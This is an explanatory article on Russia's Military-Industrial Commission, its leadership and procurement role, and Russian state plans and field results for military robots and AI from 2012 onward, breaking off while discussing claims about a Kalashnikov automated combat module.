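# Russia's Military-Industrial Commission and state plans for military robotics and AI

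## What the Commission is, who runs it and what it decides

The Military-Industrial Commission of the Russian Federation (Voenno-promyshlennaya komissiya, VPK) is the state body in which the president, the ministers responsible for defence and industry, the heads of the security services and the arms makers coordinate the equipping of the armed forces. Vladimir Putin has chaired it since September 2014. Its members discuss which kinds of weapons the country should develop, follow the ten-year plan and the yearly contracts that pay for them, and try to settle disputes between the military and the factories that supply it. The Commission does not design, buy or build weapons.

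The Commission appears in writing on military AI mostly because of robots. Dmitry Rogozin, who ran it from the early 2010s, promoted military robotics and the Advanced Research Foundation, a state fund for high-risk military research. At a session on 26 January 2017, Putin named "autonomous robotized systems" among the major areas of weapons development. According to the state news agency TASS, he added that they could change the entire armament of the general-purpose forces, the Russian term for the non-nuclear forces. Robots were one of several topics he raised at the session, along with the ground forces' mobility and radios and the punctuality of arms deliveries. Whether such a statement commits anyone to build anything depends on the Commission's powers, which Russian leaders have changed several times.

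### From the Soviet commission to the president's chair

The Commission takes its name from a Soviet body founded by the CPSU Central Committee and USSR Council of Ministers' *Об организации работ в области ракетной и военной техники*, a top-secret resolution of 6 December 1957 on rocket and military technology. The resolution opens with a reform of the whole economy that had put regional councils in charge of industry, so the leadership saw no further need for the ministries that had overseen the serial production of weapons. Weapons work still had to be coordinated, which is presumably why the leadership created the commission then. A deputy head of the Soviet government chaired it, and its decisions bound every ministry that developed or made arms. According to *Military-Industrial Commission under the Russian Government*, a short dossier from Agentura.ru, a Russian site on the security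 services, it coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons. Its authority rested on the planned economy and ended with the Soviet Union in 1991.

The Russian government revived the arrangement in 1999 as its own commission. In June 2000 Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov chaired it, with two deputy prime ministers under him and 28 other ministers, agency heads and officials as members, according to *Commission on Military-Industrial Issues*, a reference page of the Federation of American Scientists. By November 2003 the chairman was a deputy prime minister, Boris Aleshin.

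In March 2006 Putin created a new commission by presidential decree, as a permanent body to supervise how the state placed and carried out its arms orders. Another deputy prime minister, Sergei Ivanov, became chairman. Agentura.ru describes this commission as answering directly to the president, and other English accounts repeat the claim, but it worked as part of the government. In June 2012, for example, the prime minister, then Dmitry Medvedev, approved its membership and kept Rogozin as chairman, according to RIA Novosti's *Rogozin Remains Head of Military-Industrial Commission* (2012).

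On 10 September 2014, Putin moved the Commission from the government to the presidency with Decree 627. Decree 628, issued the same day, set its membership, with Putin as chair and Rogozin as his deputy. According to Interfax's *Putin heads military industrial committee, Rogozin becomes deputy* (2014), Putin said he made the move because the Commission would now deal largely with replacing imports, which meant coordinating agencies that report to the president and not to the cabinet. Bodner (2014), in *Putin Tightens Grip on Russian Defense Industry*, wrote more bluntly that Putin had stripped the government of the role.

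*Putin Takes Greater Control of Russia's Defense Sector* (RANE, 2014), a forecasting firm's analysis, gives a second explanation. It describes a balancing act between Rogozin, who was close to the arms industry, and the incoming executive secretary, Deputy Defence Minister Yury Borisov, who was close to the military. This is plausible, but it rests on a reading of personal loyalties rather than on any document, and the analysis also predicted that Rogozin would become "first deputy chairman", a post that did not exist until 2022.

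The Commission now had the president at its head, but the promotion brought it less administrative power than it might suggest. Two days earlier, Putin had agreed to abolish the two federal agencies that handled defence contracts and procurement. Medvedev listed the Ministry of Industry and Trade, the antimonopoly service and the Audit Chamber as the bodies taking over their functions, but not the Commission, according to TASS's *Putin decrees to eliminate two state defense and arms procurement bodies* (2014).

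### The Board and the people at the top

Beneath the Commission sits its Board (*kollegiya*), and English accounts regularly mix up the two. The president chairs the Commission, and its members are mostly heads of ministries and services. The Board is the standing body that deals with current business. RIA Novosti's *Путин изменил состав коллегии Военно-промышленной комиссии России* (2026), a report on a decree of July 2026, describes it as a body under the government. Its main tasks include coordinating federal agencies on defence-industry policy, military science and technology, export controls, mobilisation planning and the drawing up of the yearly arms orders. The four people whom Putin added that month give an idea of its level: a deputy director of the foreign intelligence service, a deputy interior minister and two general designers from the space industry. (A general designer is the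 engineer with overall responsibility for a class of equipment.)

The Defence Ministry also has a *kollegiya*, and even careful specialists confuse it with the Commission's Board. In *Russia's New State Armament Programme*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, Connolly and Boulègue (2018) write that Putin addressed the "Collegium of the Military-Industrial Commission" on 22 December 2017, but their footnote leads to a Kremlin page about an extended board session of the Defence Ministry. Job titles are just as easy to confuse. Oleg Bochkaryov was deputy chairman of the Commission in 2013, when it belonged to the government, but by 2018 he was deputy chairman of the Board, a lower position. A forecast from a Board official does not carry the weight of a decision by the president's Commission.

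Rogozin headed the Board from the 2014 reform until he left the government in May 2018. Borisov then became deputy prime minister for the arms industry and took over the Board, which he led until he moved to the space corporation Roscosmos in July 2022. By that December, Denis Manturov, a deputy prime minister and minister of industry and trade, headed the Board. TASS's *Medvedev becomes Putin’s first deputy in Military-Industrial Commission* lists Manturov as deputy head of the Commission and head of its Board.

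On 26 December 2022 Putin created the post of first deputy chairman of the Commission and gave it to Medvedev, who was already deputy chairman of the Security Council. The holder may call meetings and set up councils and working groups within the Commission, according to Meduza's *Putin creates new position for Medvedev* (2022). Medvedev formally outranks Manturov, but Manturov's post probably has more influence day to day, because the Board prepares the Commission's business and he also has a place in the government that approves arms orders.

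Putin changed the Commission's membership again in June 2024, after replacing his defence minister. CGTN's *Putin revamps government body supervising Russia's defense industry* (2024) lists the new members as Defence Minister Andrei Belousov, Industry Minister Anton Alikhanov and the presidential aide Alexei Dyumin. Nikolai Patrushev, the former Security Council secretary, left. Sergei Shoigu, the previous defence minister, stayed on the Commission as the new Security Council secretary. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, had said in May that Shoigu would also be a deputy to Putin on the Commission, but CGTN's summary of the decree gives only his Security Council post. Belousov, Alikhanov, Medvedev and Shoigu all appear in photographs of an April 2025 Commission meeting in *Russia Military* (2025), from the Bulgarian news agency BTA. Membership tables that show Rogozin, or Borisov as a deputy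 defence minister, date from 2018.

### From a requirement to a contract

A weapon starts as a requirement inside the Defence Ministry. Two deputy ministers have divided this work since August 2026, according to Kommersant's *Путин вернул в Минобороны должности заместителей министра по тылу и вооружению* (2026). Alexei Krivoruchko is in charge of developing new types of weapon, and General Alexander Sanchik handles weapons orders and technical support for the troops. In November Putin also restored the post of chief of armaments at the rank of deputy minister. The ministry last had such a post before 2010. It has since added a council to bring the work of civilian companies and research organisations into defence, according to Kommersant's *Минобороны создало совет по военно-гражданскому технологическому сотрудничеству* (2026).

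The Defence Ministry, representing the users, and the Ministry of Industry and Trade, representing the factories, then argue over which requirements go into the State Armament Programme, a secret plan for developing and buying weapons over about ten years. Boulègue (2025), in *Russia’s struggle to modernize its military industry*, reported such talks on the next programme and expected those who finance the war to join the dispute. The president approves the final programme. In mid-December 2017, Putin signed the one that runs to 2027, which Connolly and Boulègue valued at around 19 trillion roubles, then $306 billion.

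A line in the programme is not yet money. Each year officials turn part of it into the state defence order, under rules in the State Duma's *О государственном оборонном заказе* (2012), the law on that order. In the text in force in February 2022, the sequence runs as follows:

1. While the federal budget is in draft, the state customers (the ministries and state corporations entitled to buy) propose how much they need.
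2. The budget law fixes the total.
3. Within a month of the president's signature on that law, the government approves the order and names the customers for it.
4. The customer, for example the Defence Ministry, signs a state contract with a lead contractor, which signs further contracts with its suppliers.

The defence order is based on the armament programme, military doctrine, the mobilisation plan and decisions of the president and the government, among other things. It can cover research and development as well as purchases, so a robot can remain in the order for years as a design project without any unit receiving one.

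Spending on defence orders can fall far short of the programme. The plan for 2011–2020 set aside about 19 trillion roubles for procurement. By the end of 2017 the state had spent roughly 9 trillion on defence orders, and Connolly and Boulègue estimated that the total would reach about 13.5 trillion by 2020 if spending held at its 2017 level. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the real shortfall was larger.

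Rostec, a state corporation, is the dominant arms seller. According to the Kennan Institute, a Washington centre for Russian studies, it includes over 700 of the arms industry's roughly 1,300 companies and employs more than half a million of its roughly two million workers. Rostec oversees military research and owns factories, so it may develop a weapon and then build it. Its head, Sergey Chemezov, was on the 2018 list of Commission members, so the Commission included both the buyer and the largest seller.

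The Commission's place in this chain is less clear, because Articles 4 and 5 of the law, which cover how the defence order is drawn up and who approves it, do not mention it. The government also sets the rules of procedure, and in October 2026 ministers asked parliament for the right to set the procedure for modernising weapons, as reported in Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Кабмин могут наделить правом определять порядок модернизации вооружений* (2026).

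The Commission's visible decisions are narrower. It approves appointments. The agenda for its September 2025 meeting in Perm included approving general designers and heads for priority areas of technology, according to the Kremlin transcript, *Meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission* (President of Russia, 2025). It also has a say over timing. At a meeting in Kubinka, near Moscow, Putin said a key task was to determine when to start drafting the next armament programme, according to Interfax's *Development of new state armament program is key issue for Military-Industrial Commission*. On the content of the 2027–2036 programme, by contrast, the published Perm agenda listed a discussion of progress and resources.

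An earlier programme was meant to cover 2016–2025. In September 2013 Bochkaryov told Interfax that work on it had begun nearly three years before. Officials had made first estimates and were planning allocations but had yet to consider the list of products, and final approval would come in late 2015, he said in *Russia to endorse new state armament program in late 2015* (2013). A year later Putin, opening a session on the draft, said only that funding would follow the government's economic forecasts, which had been prepared in two variants. Russian Defense Policy's *Putin Launches GPV 2016-2025* (2014), a post on a specialist blog, notes that he avoided saying how the sum would compare with the existing programme's 20 trillion roubles. In January 2015 Borisov was still promising to submit the document that year, according to Interfax's *Russia's new state armaments program to be submitted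 to president in 2015* (2015).

Putin had told the security and economic ministries to agree on the resources, but they failed to do so. The Gaidar Institute, a Moscow economic research centre, describes a Commission meeting that again ended without a final decision. Rogozin explained afterwards that this was because the economic forecast was "floating". The recession of 2015–16 then delayed approval until December 2017, by which time the programme ran to 2027. Although the president chaired the Commission for most of this period, it could not produce a budget without the economic ministries' support.

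The Commission also has a poor record on prices. Rogozin said in 2012 that it would become a "price arbiter" between the Defence Ministry and the manufacturers. The government introduced a new pricing system in 2018, which Boulègue judges largely a failure. In 2023 the government ordered the creation of a Commission group to resolve price disputes over the defence order, much the same task that Rogozin had described in 2012.

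An instruction that Putin gives while chairing a Commission meeting can still end up in a contract, because the law bases the defence order partly on the president's decisions. But the instruction's authority then comes from the presidency, and outsiders can seldom tell whether the Commission decided something or Putin merely announced it there. Secrecy makes this harder. RT's *Путин собрал заседание военно-промышленной комиссии* (2026) reports that the Kremlin said in advance that the September 2026 meeting would be closed.

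### Remote control and autonomy

In January 2017 Putin used the phrase "autonomous robotized systems", but a robotized system need not be autonomous. In Russian official usage, a robotic system is an uncrewed military machine, and most such machines are remotely controlled. A person decides where the machine goes and what it does, driving it and firing any weapons it has over a communications link. For example, the sapper operating the Uran-6, a Russian mine-clearing vehicle, stands well clear of the minefield, watches the picture from the vehicle's cameras and drives it from a console. If the link fails, the sapper loses control of the vehicle.

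Autonomy means that a machine performs a function, such as navigating or choosing a target, without a person's command at that moment. Arena, a Russian protection system for tanks, is an example that long predates the current interest in AI. Once the crew has switched it on, its radar detects an incoming anti-tank missile, its computer works out whether the missile threatens the tank, and the system fires a charge to destroy it without waiting for an order, faster than the crew could react.

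So a tank with a crew of three can carry an autonomous weapon, and an uncrewed robot may have no autonomy. A machine can also be autonomous in only some of its functions, like a drone that holds its own course but waits for a person to pick the target and fire. Readers therefore learn little about a weapon from the word "autonomous" until the official using it specifies the function, and above all whether it includes the choice of target.

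## The plans for military robots and AI, 2012 to 2021

Dmitry Rogozin's main argument for robots was that they keep soldiers alive. In Voronezh, he said the armament programme then planned to 2025 would favour new types of weapon over upgrades of old ones. He included drones and robots because the army had to "remove a human from the lethal area", according to Interfax's *State's 2025 armament program to prioritize new models*. On television he promised "intelligent weapons" by 2025 as part of the state armament programme, according to UAWire's *Kremlin*.

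Russia was also behind the developed NATO countries, by an estimated five to ten years in key technologies of military robotics, according to a survey by Rubtsov, Boshlyakov and colleagues, engineers at the Bauman technical university in Moscow. The US army, they wrote, had about 20,000 robotic systems, half of them mobile robots. Most specialised Russian robots weighed no more than 200 kilograms and struggled even on mildly rough ground. Developers who wanted to convert a standard army vehicle had to wait for the Defence Ministry's departments to agree to release one. Bauman builds robots for the state, so its engineers had a reason to stress the gap, but they also reported successes. Their converted T-72 tank, Alisa, had followed a set route by itself at up to 40 km/h, about as well as a third-class army driver.

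### The Advanced Research Foundation and FEDOR

In May 2012 Putin ordered the government to promote breakthrough, high-risk research for defence, in a decree reproduced by the emergencies ministry, МЧС России (2022). A law of 16 October 2012 created the Advanced Research Foundation. Rogozin had campaigned for it as a Russian answer to DARPA, the US agency for high-risk military research, but it received only a few billion roubles a year, far less than the roughly $3 billion DARPA spends.

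The president appoints the foundation's director, and a board of trustees oversees its work. For several years Rogozin chaired the trustees while also running the Commission's Board. The foundation has its own law and budget, so this was a personal link between the two bodies more than a chain of command. They worked closely on robotics. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a study for the US Army, cites an October 2015 radio interview in which Igor Denisov, the foundation's deputy director, and Oleg Martyanov, a member of the Commission's Board by 2017, explained Russian robots together. In December 2015 Putin created a National Centre for the Development of Technologies and Basic Elements of Robotics by Decree 623 and placed it inside the foundation.

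The foundation's best-known project is FEDOR, a humanoid robot that the company Android Technics originally developed for rescue work. An operator wearing a sensor suit could make it copy his movements. In April 2017 Rogozin published a video of FEDOR firing pistols with both hands and added that Russia was not building a Terminator. He took over Roscosmos the next year, and in August 2019 FEDOR flew to the International Space Station. After its return the developer said that it would not fly again because its design did not suit work outside the station. No army unit is known to have received one. The project tested joints, controls and software, which was a reasonable use of a research fund's money, but it gave almost no indication of what the army would soon receive.

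### The 2014 programme and the bodies behind it

The Defence Ministry had its own plan. Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, approved a target programme for military robotics in October 2014, according to Sergei Popov, head of the ministry's robotics centre, in Military Review's *Artificial intelligence recruits young scientists*, a translated interview from about early 2016. Deputy Defence Minister Pavel Popov announced the programme that December. Sputnik's *Russia Approves Program to Develop Military Robots* (2014) reports that he justified it by the safety of soldiers, the length of Russia's border and the need to operate in places too dangerous for people, including the Arctic. The report gives no number of robots or share of equipment, but it mentions a ministry commission on robotics chaired by Shoigu. This commission was separate from the Military-Industrial Commission, though the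 two are easily confused in English texts.

The ministry has not published the programme, but *Решение XII Всероссийской научно-практической конференции «Перспективные системы и задачи управления»* (2017), the resolution of a robotics conference in Dombai, gives the programme's title as "Creation of Advanced Military Robotics for the Period to 2025 with a Forecast to 2030". The resolution also lists a concept for the *use* of military robots to 2030 and a concept for the *robotisation* of ground and naval weapons to 2025. Military drones have a separate concept. References to "the concept" could therefore be to any of three documents with two different end dates, which matters for the 30 percent target.

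In a 2015 article on trends in military robotics, the Russian specialists Khripunov, Chirov and Blagodaryashchev credit the ministry with starting the work but call its early documents fragmentary and unsystematic. They say nobody had used numbers to justify which tasks robots should take over or to show how much robots would add. According to them, the requirements rested mostly on expert opinion, which was partly influenced by departmental interests, and the resulting machines were individually decent but built to unrelated designs. They list a method for calculating how many robots the army needed among the things still to be developed. In his interview, more than a year after Shoigu had approved the programme, Sergei Popov describes the same task as future work in nearly the same words.

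Popov's organisation, the Main Research and Testing Centre for Robotics, was the ministry's lead research body in the field. The government ordered its creation on 15 February 2014. It tested machines, drafted military standards, examined proposals from companies and kept a register of manufacturers. Popov said that since 2011 the number of drones in the forces had grown ninefold, naval robots fourfold and ground robots threefold, but he gave no starting numbers, so the totals could still have been small.

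The ministry's research directorate, known as GUNID, worked closer to the troops, taking new machines to army exercises and arguing for their adoption. In March 2018 one of its officers, Colonel Oleg Pomazuyev, said that the army would receive Nerekhta, a small tracked robot. The ministry had tested it in winter conditions three months earlier to determine its role in combined-arms battle, according to Interfax (2018). According to an article on RallyPoint, a US military networking site, the ministry also held a yearly conference on the robotisation of the armed forces from 2016, partly to work out what the troops would need over the next 10 to 20 years and to justify the development work. Such a conference would ordinarily be held before the development programme began.

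ERA, a "military innovation technopolis" at Anapa on the Black Sea, came last. Putin ordered its creation in 2018. It brings together laboratories, companies and conscripts with science degrees to do research, and it does not buy weapons. In 2022 three ERA researchers, Panamareva, Antropov and Khusnutdinov, were still reviewing the different ways of classifying military robots, which shows how unsettled the field remained.

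The Commission's role is clearest in the April 2017 conference at Dombai. The Commission's Board supported the event, which drew more than 250 specialists from over 100 organisations, and Martyanov chaired the organising committee. The conference resolution listed several problems. Developers and the military had paid too little attention to how robots would be used, so they could not set requirements ahead of time. Common technical standards were unfinished, and few people had worked on connecting robots to the army's command systems. The conference could only recommend remedies, and on standards it asked the Ministry of Industry and Trade only to consider finding the money. The Board's coordinating role seems to have been weak, since it could bring the parties together but the ministries kept control of the budgets.

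### The 30 percent target

Much Western writing on Russian military AI includes the claim that Russia planned to make 30 percent of its forces robotic. In one version the target was 30 percent of military equipment by 2025, and in another the Commission approved a target of 30 percent of "combat power" by 2030.

The version of the claim about combat power goes back at least to an article by the defence news site Defense Update, which the blog The Dragon's Tales reposted on 4 January 2016 as *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (2016). According to the article, remotely controlled and robotic platforms would make up about 30 percent of Russian combat power in ten years, under a programme "approved by the Russian Military Industrial Committee". The article cited no document or official. Ten years from then was about 2025, the year the blog put in its headline.

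Three days later, the Russian state outlet Sputnik published *Universal Soldiers* (2016), which repeated the sentence almost word for word but left out the mention of the Commission. The sentence appears directly below a quotation from Pavel Popov, who had told the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that the troops would receive some new robots in 2016. The quotation contains no percentage, but a hurried reader could attribute the figure to Popov. This is the earliest Russian appearance of the target that can be dated, and Sputnik seems to have copied it from a foreign website. Defense Update presumably had a source for the number, so an older Russian statement may well exist.

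In March 2017, Sputnik's *Metal Warriors* (2017), citing the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, reported that the Russian armed forces' concept document for robotic systems called for robots to reach 30 percent of the overall structure of military equipment by 2025. The article quotes Alexander Mironov, the head of GUNID, but does not attribute the figure to him. Thomas reports that an S. Popov, probably the head of the robotics centre, gave the same share and year that August in the Defence Ministry's journal *Armeyskiy Sbornik*. Together, these reports are decent evidence that the ministry had a goal of 30 percent by 2025.

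The evidence that the Commission adopted the programme is much weaker, consisting of one unsourced clause in Defense Update. Russian accounts say the defence minister approved it. Perhaps someone confused the Commission with Shoigu's robotics commission. The Commission did have a robotics group, which according to Defense Update set minimum requirements for how robots should move, navigate and define targets. Some form of endorsement is therefore possible, but nobody has produced a Commission decision adopting the programme.

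The year 2030 could have come from the concept on the use of robots or from the United States. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2016 Russian paper that says US forces expected robots to make up 30 percent of their combat vehicles by 2030. According to Army Recognition, the Russian weekly *Military-Industrial Courier* gave a figure of 30 percent by 2025 for US ground forces. Congress had written a similar goal into the defence authorisation act for 2001, which called for a third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. Russian planners may have borrowed a round American number. This is a guess, but it would explain why specialists were still looking for a way to calculate how many robots the army needed.

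None of these texts explains what to count. Thomas found Russian authors complaining that people call anything from a radio-controlled toy to a smart missile a robot, and Denisov's definition included remote-controlled platforms. As an invented example, suppose an army has 10,000 crewed vehicles and guns at 100 million roubles each, 500 ground robots at 50 million roubles each, and 5,000 small drones at 200,000 roubles each.

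| Method of counting | Uncrewed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items, leaving out small drones | 500 | 10,500 | 4.8% |
| Items, including small drones | 5,500 | 15,500 | 35.5% |
| Value, including small drones | 26 billion roubles | 1,026 billion roubles | 2.5% |

By the second method, the army exceeds its target without adding any ground robots. It would need only about 3,800 of the drones to reach 30 percent, and together they would cost less than eight of its crewed vehicles. "Combat power" is an even worse measure because it has no agreed unit. The title of the 2025 concept covers ground and naval weapons, which suggests that aircraft were not meant to count, but *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*'s phrase about the overall structure of equipment suggests that they were.

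The ministry had meant to finish the work by 2025, but no official seems to have announced a result that year. In April Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said that industry and volunteer organisations had delivered several hundred ground robots in 2024 and that deliveries would rise significantly, according to TASS's *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army* (2025). The army has thousands of tanks and other armoured vehicles, so several hundred robots are far below 30 percent of its ground equipment. In December Putin said that production of tanks and other heavy armour had grown 2.2 times since 2022, light armoured vehicles 3.7 times and military aviation equipment 4.6 times. The list in www1.ru (2025) has no entry for robots. The same year Burenok, writing in the Russian journal *Armament and Economics*, recommended robotisation as the main way to fix the weaknesses of ground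 weapons and listed the research still to be done.

### Putin's remark and the national AI plans

Talking to pupils about science at a televised lesson in Yaroslavl on 1 September 2017, Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Many analysts cite the line, including Nadibaidze (2022) in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*. Putin went on to say that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge, as it does with nuclear technology. Without that context, the line reads like a declaration of an arms race. He announced no programme, and the Commission had nothing to do with the event. His call for autonomous systems at the Commission's session in January 2017 is better evidence of military planning, because the people who order and make weapons attended.

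The fullest English account of what followed is *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021), which CNA, a US research organisation, produced for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The team spent a year collecting Russian laws, official statements, company material and military journals, and published more than twenty newsletters during that time. The study's section on government relies largely on official documents, while its military section relies more on Russian news reports. The team also warns that many of the people it cites may not understand AI. The study is therefore a good guide to who announced what, but less reliable on which weapons work.

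CNA's account traces the government's first AI proposal to a conference in March 2018. The Defence Ministry hosted it with the Ministry of Science and Higher Education and the Academy of Sciences. In this account, the Commission was not a host. Participants agreed on ten recommendations, which analysts often call Russia's 2018 AI roadmap. They included a yearly conference, a training system and a consortium to unite the state's work on AI and big data, but did not mention private companies.

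The initiative then passed to Sber, the state-controlled bank formerly called Sberbank, which drafted the national AI strategy that Putin told the government to prepare in February 2019. The strategy, approved that October, guides state AI programmes to 2030. It contains the first definition of AI in Russian law, as technology that imitates human cognitive functions and achieves results at least comparable to those of human intellectual work on specific tasks. It includes no details of funding.

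Sber also wrote a separate roadmap, published the same month, which put the cost of developing AI through 2024 at 392 billion roubles, with 57 billion to come from the budget. The project that was to carry out the strategy had shrunk to around 36 billion by August 2020. That December Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko gave Putin a new total of 86.5 billion. Sber, which had drafted the strategy, was to pay most of it, 55 billion, and the federal budget would supply 24.6 billion.

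These were civilian plans, and the Commission has no visible role in them. It was closer to the armament programme to 2027, whose preparation it had followed, but because of secrecy outsiders cannot tell how much of that programme's money went to robots. The programme was approved late, in December 2017, which probably hurt work on robots. In April 2017 the Dombai resolution still listed the armament programme for 2011–2020 among the documents governing that work. The robotics plan therefore had to draw on an older armament programme for its first three years.

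Edmonds and colleagues describe Russian AI as clusters of government, state-company, military, academic and private bodies, in which state-owned companies lead and the federal government funds much of the work. Some Russians worried that this dependence on the state discouraged initiative and risk-taking. The Commission does not appear in the study's summary or in its account of the national AI documents, where Sber features at almost every step. This fits the division of labour, since the Commission deals with weapons and the study covers defence bodies separately, but it is still evidence against the idea that the Commission was directing Russian AI as a whole.

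## How the robots performed and how much control stayed with people

### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is a tracked vehicle the size of a small tank, with a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and rocket-propelled flamethrowers. The Defence Ministry wanted it to scout and provide fire support for troops, especially in towns. Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, writes that its designers meant it to work in teams of three or four, with a maximum distance from the operator of 3 km for a single vehicle and 6 km for a team.

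In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a senior researcher at one of the ministry's own institutes, told a conference at the naval academy in St Petersburg how the Uran-9 had performed in Syria. Among low-rise buildings, operators could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away on average, instead of the promised 3 km, according to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half, which is long enough for an enemy to destroy the vehicle or tow it away.

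The sensors could identify targets at no more than 2 km. One optical station, meant to detect enemy sights and observation devices, failed to do so and produced false signals. The cannon fired late six times and failed once. Neither the weapons nor the sights were stabilised, so the vehicle had to stop to shoot. The anonymous blog btvtinfo (2019) gives a longer list, with eight faults in the missile-launching circuits, two failures of the thermal sight and operators' screens that showed a coarse monochrome picture. The rollers and suspension springs were also unreliable.

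A factory can fix rollers and guns, but the radio link is a harder problem because buildings block signals however good the radio is. Allik and colleagues describe three ways around this: a cable, which can snag; a drone that relays the signal; and software that lets the vehicle carry on alone.

All these figures come from Anisimov's talk, so agreement between the English accounts does not independently confirm them. The figures also leave out how many missions or hours the trial covered, so the rate of control failures cannot be calculated. Still, a ministry researcher had little obvious reason to invent faults in a Russian weapon.

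It is less certain that the Uran-9 saw combat. Yury Borisov, then deputy defence minister, confirmed that the military had tested it in Syria. But SOFREP, a US military news site, pointed out that the media had often shown the mine-clearing Uran-6 there and never the Uran-9, although Russia wanted to publicise the Uran-9 for export. *Advanced Military Technology in Russia* (Chatham House, 2021) calls the trial "near-combat". If so, the results look worse, because the vehicle struggled without a serious opponent.

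Anisimov concluded that for the next 10 to 15 years such robots could not take an effective part in ordinary combat. He suggested using them once, against fixed and fortified positions, alongside other troops and with repair crews close by.

No official seems to have answered his list point by point. An upgrade reported in September 2018 raised the number of flamethrower rockets from six to twelve but addressed none of his complaints. In January 2019 Vladimir Dmitriev, head of the arms maker Kalashnikov, said that the army had adopted the Uran-9, according to Task & Purpose. Kalashnikov controls the company that builds it. Dmitriev added that the first production batch was nearly finished and that the Uran-9 would be the base for a family of vehicles, according to Army Guide.

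The army was still learning how to use the Uran-9 after adopting it. In 2021 the ministry announced a unit of 20 Uran-9s to study how to employ them over the next few years, and the commander of the land forces said that trial operation would start in 2022, three years after Dmitriev's announcement. The vehicles scouted and provided fire support in the Zapad-2021 exercise. They do not appear to have played a visible part in Ukraine, and United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet with an interest in mocking them, ran a headline about the robot tank breaking down before it saw combat.

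Allik and colleagues interpret the failures more generously. They argue that by testing their machines near a real war, Russian engineers learned things that many NATO members had no chance to learn. That is fair, and Anisimov's list was detailed enough to be useful, though that does not mean anyone acted on it.

### Marker and Okhotnik

Marker had more ambitious software but involved fewer vehicles. The Advanced Research Foundation commissioned it from Android Technics, the company behind FEDOR, and work began in March 2018, according to Army Technology. The foundation used the vehicle to test computer vision, self-driving and the control of groups of robots. Nadibaidze reports that in 2021 a Marker patrolled the Vostochny cosmodrome by itself, using cameras and other sensors to avoid obstacles. The patrol is some of the better evidence that Russian ground robots can operate autonomously,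 though it involved driving around a guarded site rather than fighting.

Dmitry Rogozin, by then out of office and leading a group of volunteers in Ukraine, announced on 2 February 2023 that Marker robots had reached the Donbas. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, he promised to load them with target images and combat algorithms and fit them with anti-tank weapons. Army Recognition repeated the claim that a Marker would choose the most important target by itself and hit it with suitable firepower.

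*Russia Says It Will Fast-Track Testing of Tank-Killing Robot in Ukraine* (Hauptman, 2023) reports that only five Markers existed and that Rogozin was sending four of them. Bendett told Hauptman that developers had always presented Marker as a proof of concept, so the deployment raised more questions than it answered. Bendett predicted in Popular Science's *Russia’s robot tanklet is being pitched as an anti-armor tool* that people would probably steer the Markers remotely to avoid losing them, and saw "a significant PR element". Nobody seems to have published evidence since then of a Marker hitting a tank or of the army ordering more.

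The S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter") is a jet-powered attack drone of more than 20 tonnes. Sukhoi began work on it in 2012 and first flew it in 2019. The pilot of a Su-57 fighter is supposed to direct several Okhotniks at once, and the ministry planned to give them onboard AI so that they could also operate alone. Frontliner's *The downed Russian Sukhoi S-70 Okhotnik-B drone in Ukraine* lists the promises that followed, including talk of autonomous attack by Alexei Krivoruchko, a deputy defence minister. Early in 2023 Sergey Chemezov, the head of Rostec, said that serial production had begun, but a Russian commentator later expected it only in the second half of 2024.

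On 5 October 2024 a Russian fighter, apparently a Su-57, shot down an Okhotnik drone near Kostyantynivka, in a part of eastern Ukraine that Ukrainian forces held. Unnamed Russian officials said that it had malfunctioned on a test flight, but Janes, a defence publisher, concluded from the footage that Russia was flying real missions with it. EurAsian Times' *Russia’s 1st “Stealth” Aircraft Shot Down* describes the remains of a glide bomb at the crash site, which support Janes's conclusion, although the flight could have been both a test and a bombing mission.

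Analysts quoted in the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* thought the Russians had lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. If so, its onboard computer could not bring it home, or its controllers did not trust it to do so. But a mechanical fault would explain the loss equally well, and then the loss would not be evidence about the drone's autonomy. Russia then fired an Iskander missile at the wreck, but Ukrainian soldiers had already removed important parts, according to The Independent.

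### The smaller ground robots

Allik and colleagues catalogue about twenty Russian ground robots, many of which never got beyond exhibitions. Four come up often in English-language accounts. The table combines their catalogue with what Chatham House and Nadibaidze report.

| Robot | Purpose | Control | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerekhta, 2 tonnes | Scouting, fire support, carrying supplies | Remote | Officers announced its adoption; took part in Zapad-2021; numbers unknown |
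| Soratnik, 7 tonnes | Scouting, fire support, patrols | Remote, with a reported automatic mode | No known adoption; reported trial in near-combat conditions |
| Platforma-M, 0.8 tonnes | Scouting, fire support, patrols, mine work | Remote, up to 1.5 km | Special forces reportedly received some in 2016; took part in Zapad-2021 |
| Vikhr, 15 tonnes | Scouting and combat, on an infantry fighting vehicle | Remote or with a crew | No known adoption |

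In 2021 a Rostec official said that Udar, a close relative of Vikhr, would in the future be able to move around the battlefield by itself. Overall, Nadibaidze found that the uncrewed vehicles in use were still remotely operated.

### Two claims about robots that decide

In July 2017 a Kalashnikov spokeswoman told TASS that the company would soon show a fully automated combat module, a weapon mount with a neural network that could identify targets and make decisions. A neural network is software that learns from examples, in this case pictures of possible targets. Such software could pick out a vehicle in a clear image in 2017, but it was unclear from the announcement whether Kalashnikov's module could tell friend from foe in battle or would fire without a person's approval.

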